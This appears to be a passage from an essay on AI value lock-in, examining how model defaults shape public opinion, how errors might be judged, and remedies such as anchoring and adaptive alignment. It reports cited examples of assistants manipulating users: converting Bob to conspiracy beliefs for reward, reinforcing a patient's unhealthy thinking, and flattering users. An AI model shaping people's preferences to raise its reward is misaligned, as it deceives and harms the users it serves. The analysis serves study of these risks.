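Removing a bad default from a model does not undo its effect on people's opinions. In the S-shaped loop with *k* = 6, suppose that a default has moved the strong-duty share from 49% to 51%, just over the boundary, and that the company then removes it. The share still keeps rising towards 93%. To reverse this, a later influence would have to push the share back below 50%, which takes about 1.5 points after one trip round the loop, 5 points after four and 35 after ten. The model is as easy to change at each stage, but the shift in opinion becomes much harder to reverse, so an error that was easy to fix in the first year could be too hard to fix in the tenth.

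This argument depends on a feedback gain above 1, which nobody has shown for moral or political values. With a lower gain, opinion would drift back. The evidence on individuals is mixed. Hackenburg and colleagues found that about a seventh of the effect of persuasive AI conversations remained after five to ten months.

People must also notice a bad default before they can replace it. Users of the flattering model could compare it with the version they had used the week before, but they would have had no such comparison if every model had behaved the same way from the start. If all assistants treated a frail mother's care as a problem for whichever child asked, and never suggested consulting the other siblings, few users would see this as a company's choice. In Forethought's essay on stickiness, James Tillman warns that some defaults may become so entrenched that people struggle even to see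 that they could be different. He expects companies to correct specific, easily noticed behaviours without much difficulty, but to find broad attitudes harder to change.

The profit motive for replacing a bad default is weakest where the benefit comes from variety. In the model by Tomašev and colleagues, strong social ties pull groups that live under different conditions towards one average set of values. If a strong-duty share of 80% suits a rural region with many relatives nearby and 40% suits a city, a common share of 60% leaves both 20 points from what suits them. Avoiding this would benefit everyone in both places, but nobody can charge for it. Suppose that a person who switches to a less popular assistant loses £5 worth of convenience, and that the added variety is worth a thousandth of a penny to each of 50 million people. The switch is worth £500 to the country, but the person who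 makes it receives almost none of that.

Experimenting with defaults has the same problem. Liebowitz and Margolis discuss a model by the economist Robin Cowan, in which people choose between technologies whose merits nobody yet knows. Each trial improves the technology and reveals how good it is. People who consider only their own benefit try fewer alternatives than a planner who counted everyone's benefit would. Liebowitz and Margolis accept that this failure could in principle be remedied, though they would still count the cost of organising everyone.

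### When people prefer the equilibrium they are in

Liebowitz and Margolis define an inefficient path as one whose total benefits are smaller than those of a known alternative. In the debate over QWERTY and Dvorak keyboards, both sides could at least agree on what to measure, because words per minute mean the same to typists on either keyboard. Defaults in AI values may be harder to compare, because the benefits of a default depend on people's values, which the default may have changed.

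Suppose people with the strong-duty view rate a country's family-based care system at 10 and a public one at 6, and people with the limited-duty view rate them the other way round. In a country with a 70% strong-duty share, the family system scores 880 points per hundred people and the public system 720. In a country with a 30% share, the totals are reversed. Each country would lose 160 points per hundred people by adopting the other's system, even if the change were free. A cost-benefit test would therefore reveal no error in either country, even if one had reached its values by accident.

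*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses the same problem for a single user. In one example, an assistant can show a user, Bob, conspiracy theories that turn him into a believer. Bob would rate the first exposure at −100, but as a believer he would rate each later one at +100. Over ten rounds, an assistant that always shows him conspiracy theories earns 800 points, while one that leaves him alone earns none. Training that rewards his satisfaction at each moment would therefore teach the assistant to convert him.

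An assistant that serves Bob's initial preferences would leave him alone, which seems better. But if he already believed in conspiracy theories when training began, it would keep feeding them to him. Carroll and colleagues note that the same numbers can also describe a different story, in which most people would welcome the change. We can't tell from the mathematics alone which of Bob's two sets of preferences ought to count.

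Several standards could fill this gap, and each would find different errors.

One test counts an outcome as an error if people would have rejected it before the AI influenced them. This guards against manipulation, but it also counts every genuine change of mind as an error. Carroll and colleagues describe a therapy chatbot that learns a patient's unhealthy ways of thinking as his preferences and then encourages them.

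One test in Kanwal and Tran's *Constructive Alignment* (2026) is whether a person, looking back, still supports the whole course of events. This test detects regret, though the answer depends on when someone asks, and it misses influence that succeeds completely. In an example from Carroll and colleagues, Alice asks her assistant to keep her away from unhealthy food, but it soothes her worries about health instead, and she ends up satisfied.

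Under a test of agreement across value profiles, an outcome is an error only if people with each profile would call it worse. Carroll and colleagues compare eight notions of alignment, including a similar rule that rewards influence only when it is unambiguously desirable. Each of the eight either permits undesirable influence or is so cautious that the assistant should do nothing in many situations.

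Harms that everyone recognises, which might include untreated illness or carers falling into poverty, are easier to measure than values, but measuring them settles few disputes about how to share a burden. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) offers a related test that distinguishes satisfying a preference that AI has induced from holding an informed commitment that one could still revise. To apply it, a researcher could ask in either country whether a daughter who changed her mind would find an affordable place in a care home.

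The table applies the four standards to three imaginary histories. In each, an AI default has influenced a country where 30% of people held the strong-duty view.

| Standard | The share rises to 70%, and people are content | The share rises to 70%, and many daughters regret leaving their jobs | Families and the state each leave care to the other, and more old people fall ill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier preferences | Error | Error | Error |
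| Later preferences | No error | Error | Error, unless people have come to accept it |
| Agreement across profiles | No error | Error only if people with both views object | Error |
| Recognised harms | No error | Error only if the lost jobs caused poverty or illness | Error |

Agreement and recognised harms are the safest grounds for calling an outcome an avoidable mistake, because a feedback loop can't easily change them. But neither gives a reason to fault the first history, which most resembles value lock-in. Someone could still object that a company's accident decided who does the work of care, but this is an objection to how the outcome came about.

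### Equilibria that people dislike

People sometimes disapprove of the equilibrium they live in. In *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026), Nikita Kazeev and Bui Nhat Huyen Phan describe values and institutions as a joint equilibrium, in which each keeps the other in place. They cite surveys from Iraq, Jordan, Lebanon and Egypt in which about nine in ten respondents said that people commonly get jobs through personal connections. An applicant who refuses to use connections there will probably fail, and others will take the failure as proof that playing fair is pointless. New laws may change little because people still expect the old behaviour.

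Kazeev and Phan argue that an AI trained to follow local preferences would strengthen the values half of this equilibrium by giving people polished justifications and practical advice for using connections. They support the general mechanism with historical research, such as the finding that descendants of the African populations most exposed to the slave trades still trust other people less. But none of this research involved AI, so their claim about preference-following models is a prediction.

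Such an equilibrium could be an avoidable error even by the sceptics' definition, because everyone might gain by switching together even though nobody would gain by switching alone. Kazeev and Phan say that people generally want a prosperous, fair society with high trust, but that their everyday choices under bad institutions help prevent one.

Their remedy is to hold every model to a fixed "floor" of competence, factual accuracy, honesty and respect for the rule of law. They consider the objection that this floor is itself a Western bundle of values. They grant that any defence of it belongs to some tradition, but reply that each part can be checked against something other than public approval, as accuracy can be checked against the facts. This defence is reasonable for accuracy but less so for lawfulness, because judging whether rules are fair and predictable takes more interpretation.

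The floor also does not settle questions of filial duty. Kazeev and Phan treat individualism and collectivism as a legitimate disagreement, and say advice is incompetent if it ignores a culture's reliance on family in old age. Models that adapted to local opinion on such questions would reinforce whichever view an early accident had favoured. Kazeev and Phan also want models to present the range of reasonable views, which would limit this reinforcement.

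A default can undermine the values that made people want it. *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (2026) models a population of selfish people and conditional cooperators, who cooperate if others do. An AI with moral commitments appeals to the cooperators, but using it makes them easier to exploit. If preferences spread according to material success, selfishness spreads and demand for moral AI shrinks. The model is purely theoretical, but it shows that feedback between AI and values need not be self-reinforcing.

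### Independent evidence as an anchor

Different remedies for lock-in remove different causes. An anchor lowers the feedback gain, and in the S-shaped loop with *k* = 6, an anchor weight of just over one third was enough to end lock-in.

A company could anchor a model by paying people who have nursed a parent, and who rarely use chatbots, to write and rate answers about care. Besides paying wages, the company might lose some users, because a model that gave these people a third of the influence would follow its other users less closely. Small language models degraded much less when each round of training included some original human text, but nobody has tested whether such an anchor would keep a population's values from drifting. The anchor would act only on the model, and people would go on influencing one another.

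As another anchor, Kazeev and Phan propose training models on the results of their advice instead of on users' approval. For elder care, a company might track falls, hospital admissions and carers' health. Such data would be expensive and slow to collect, and someone would still have to decide how much each result matters.

After the rollback, OpenAI chose a weaker remedy, promising in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. This should discourage flattery that people soon tire of, but the satisfaction of people the model has already influenced is not an independent standard for judging its values.

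### Several models with different characters

If several models have different defaults, one company's accidental default can't reach everyone. Users can also compare the models and notice that a default is a choice. The Music Lab experiment gives some indirect support, since an unusual result in one of its eight worlds could be recognized only by comparison with the other seven.

A variety of models would help only if they differed in more than manner. OpenAI promised to let users choose among several default personalities because no single default could suit all of them, but a cheerful and a reserved version of the same model may give the same advice about a parent. Training models that differ more deeply means duplicating expensive work, and developers can undo the variety by copying one another's models. Variety also leaves the strength of the feedback between human and AI values unchanged,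 and it could produce two locked-in groups instead of one if people choose assistants that agree with them.

### Alignment that loosens when circumstances change

Tomašev and colleagues propose that a personal assistant should influence its user less when the user's values no longer fit current conditions. In their main model, the strength of the assistant's pull, α, is constant. In the adaptive version, it changes at the rate

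*c*(α₀ − α) − ηα*g*²,

where *g* is the distance between the user's values and the environment, α₀ is the normal strength of the pull, *c* is the speed at which the pull returns to normal and η is its sensitivity to the distance. If *g* stayed constant, the pull would settle at α₀ × *c*/(*c* + η*g*²). With η*g*² four times as large as *c*, a pull of 0.8 would fall to 0.16.

When a family's relatives move abroad, care at home may no longer be practical. With the model's other settings at their defaults, after a sudden change like this, a user closes half the gap in about 120 time steps if the pull stays at 0.8, and in about 33 if it stays at 0.16. Without an assistant, it would take 14 steps.

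In the simulations, however, loosening the pull was not enough, because the assistant's picture of the user stayed near the old values and drew the user back once the pull returned to normal. Tomašev and colleagues therefore also let the assistant learn faster when the gap *g* is large, at the speed λ₀ + η′*g*², where λ₀ is its normal learning speed and η′ its sensitivity to the gap. They warn that rapid adjustment could make the system swing back and forth.

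The evidence for this remedy consists of equations and simulations, in which it mainly shortens a lag. The remedy also depends on measuring the gap between people's values and their circumstances, and a company would need a proxy for that gap. Usage would be a poor proxy because people in the model use the assistant less only when it misjudges their values. At the default settings, with conditions changing at a steady rate, a user whose values are 40 time steps behind their circumstances would still use the assistant about 99.8% of the time.

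The signal is also weak where institutions follow opinion. In the earlier example, a first model with a default of 80% eventually moved both opinion and institutions from 50% to 60%. The gap between them never exceeded about 8 points, so a rule that responds to this gap would barely react while the assistant moved the whole society. The rule would also respond to a gap regardless of whether the change behind it was good or bad. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that if conditions moved towards eroding human rights, an assistant that held people to their earlier values might protect them.

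### Preparing to switch

Tillman recommends that companies prepare alternatives to important defaults before they need them, which he calls building transition infrastructure. A company could write a second specification, create training examples and tests for it, and try it in a smaller model or a limited release. This would make the model easier to change, which is the part of the problem that a company controls.

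OpenAI's April 2025 rollback is good evidence that such preparation works for a single fault, since the company could restore a model it already had. A default that all earlier versions share would be harder to replace. Preparing for it would take staff time and computing power, so a company could do this for only a few defaults. Tillman's main candidate for such preparation is how readily a model accepts human correction, which he would like companies to be able to reduce in future. He admits this is controversial.

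Preparation would matter most if models began to improve very quickly. Tillman expects that if new generations appeared every week, managers under pressure would keep the existing specification as the safe choice, even for a much more capable system.

### The first setting of a default

The remaining remedy is to take more care when a new use of AI appears and people don't yet have settled expectations about it, so that early accidents have less influence. One of Tillman's examples is an assistant that can see its user's room through a camera. In a frail mother's flat, it might notice that she has begun to miss meals. If the first such assistants always told her children, families could come to expect constant monitoring, and a later assistant that respected her privacy might seem negligent.

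Deliberation takes time, during which a less careful competitor might set the default instead. Deliberation could also entrench a bad choice more firmly than chance would. Cantner and Vannuccini warn that a government's intervention can itself be the small event that puts an economy on an inefficient path, and the same applies to a company. The evidence that first moves matter comes from urn models and from experiments such as the one by Macy and colleagues, in which the first ten people's answers predicted much of what later participants did. Nobody has run a similar test on AI defaults. A company could do so by giving random groups of households different initial defaults, asking both parents and children about the results, and announcing in advance when it would reconsider.
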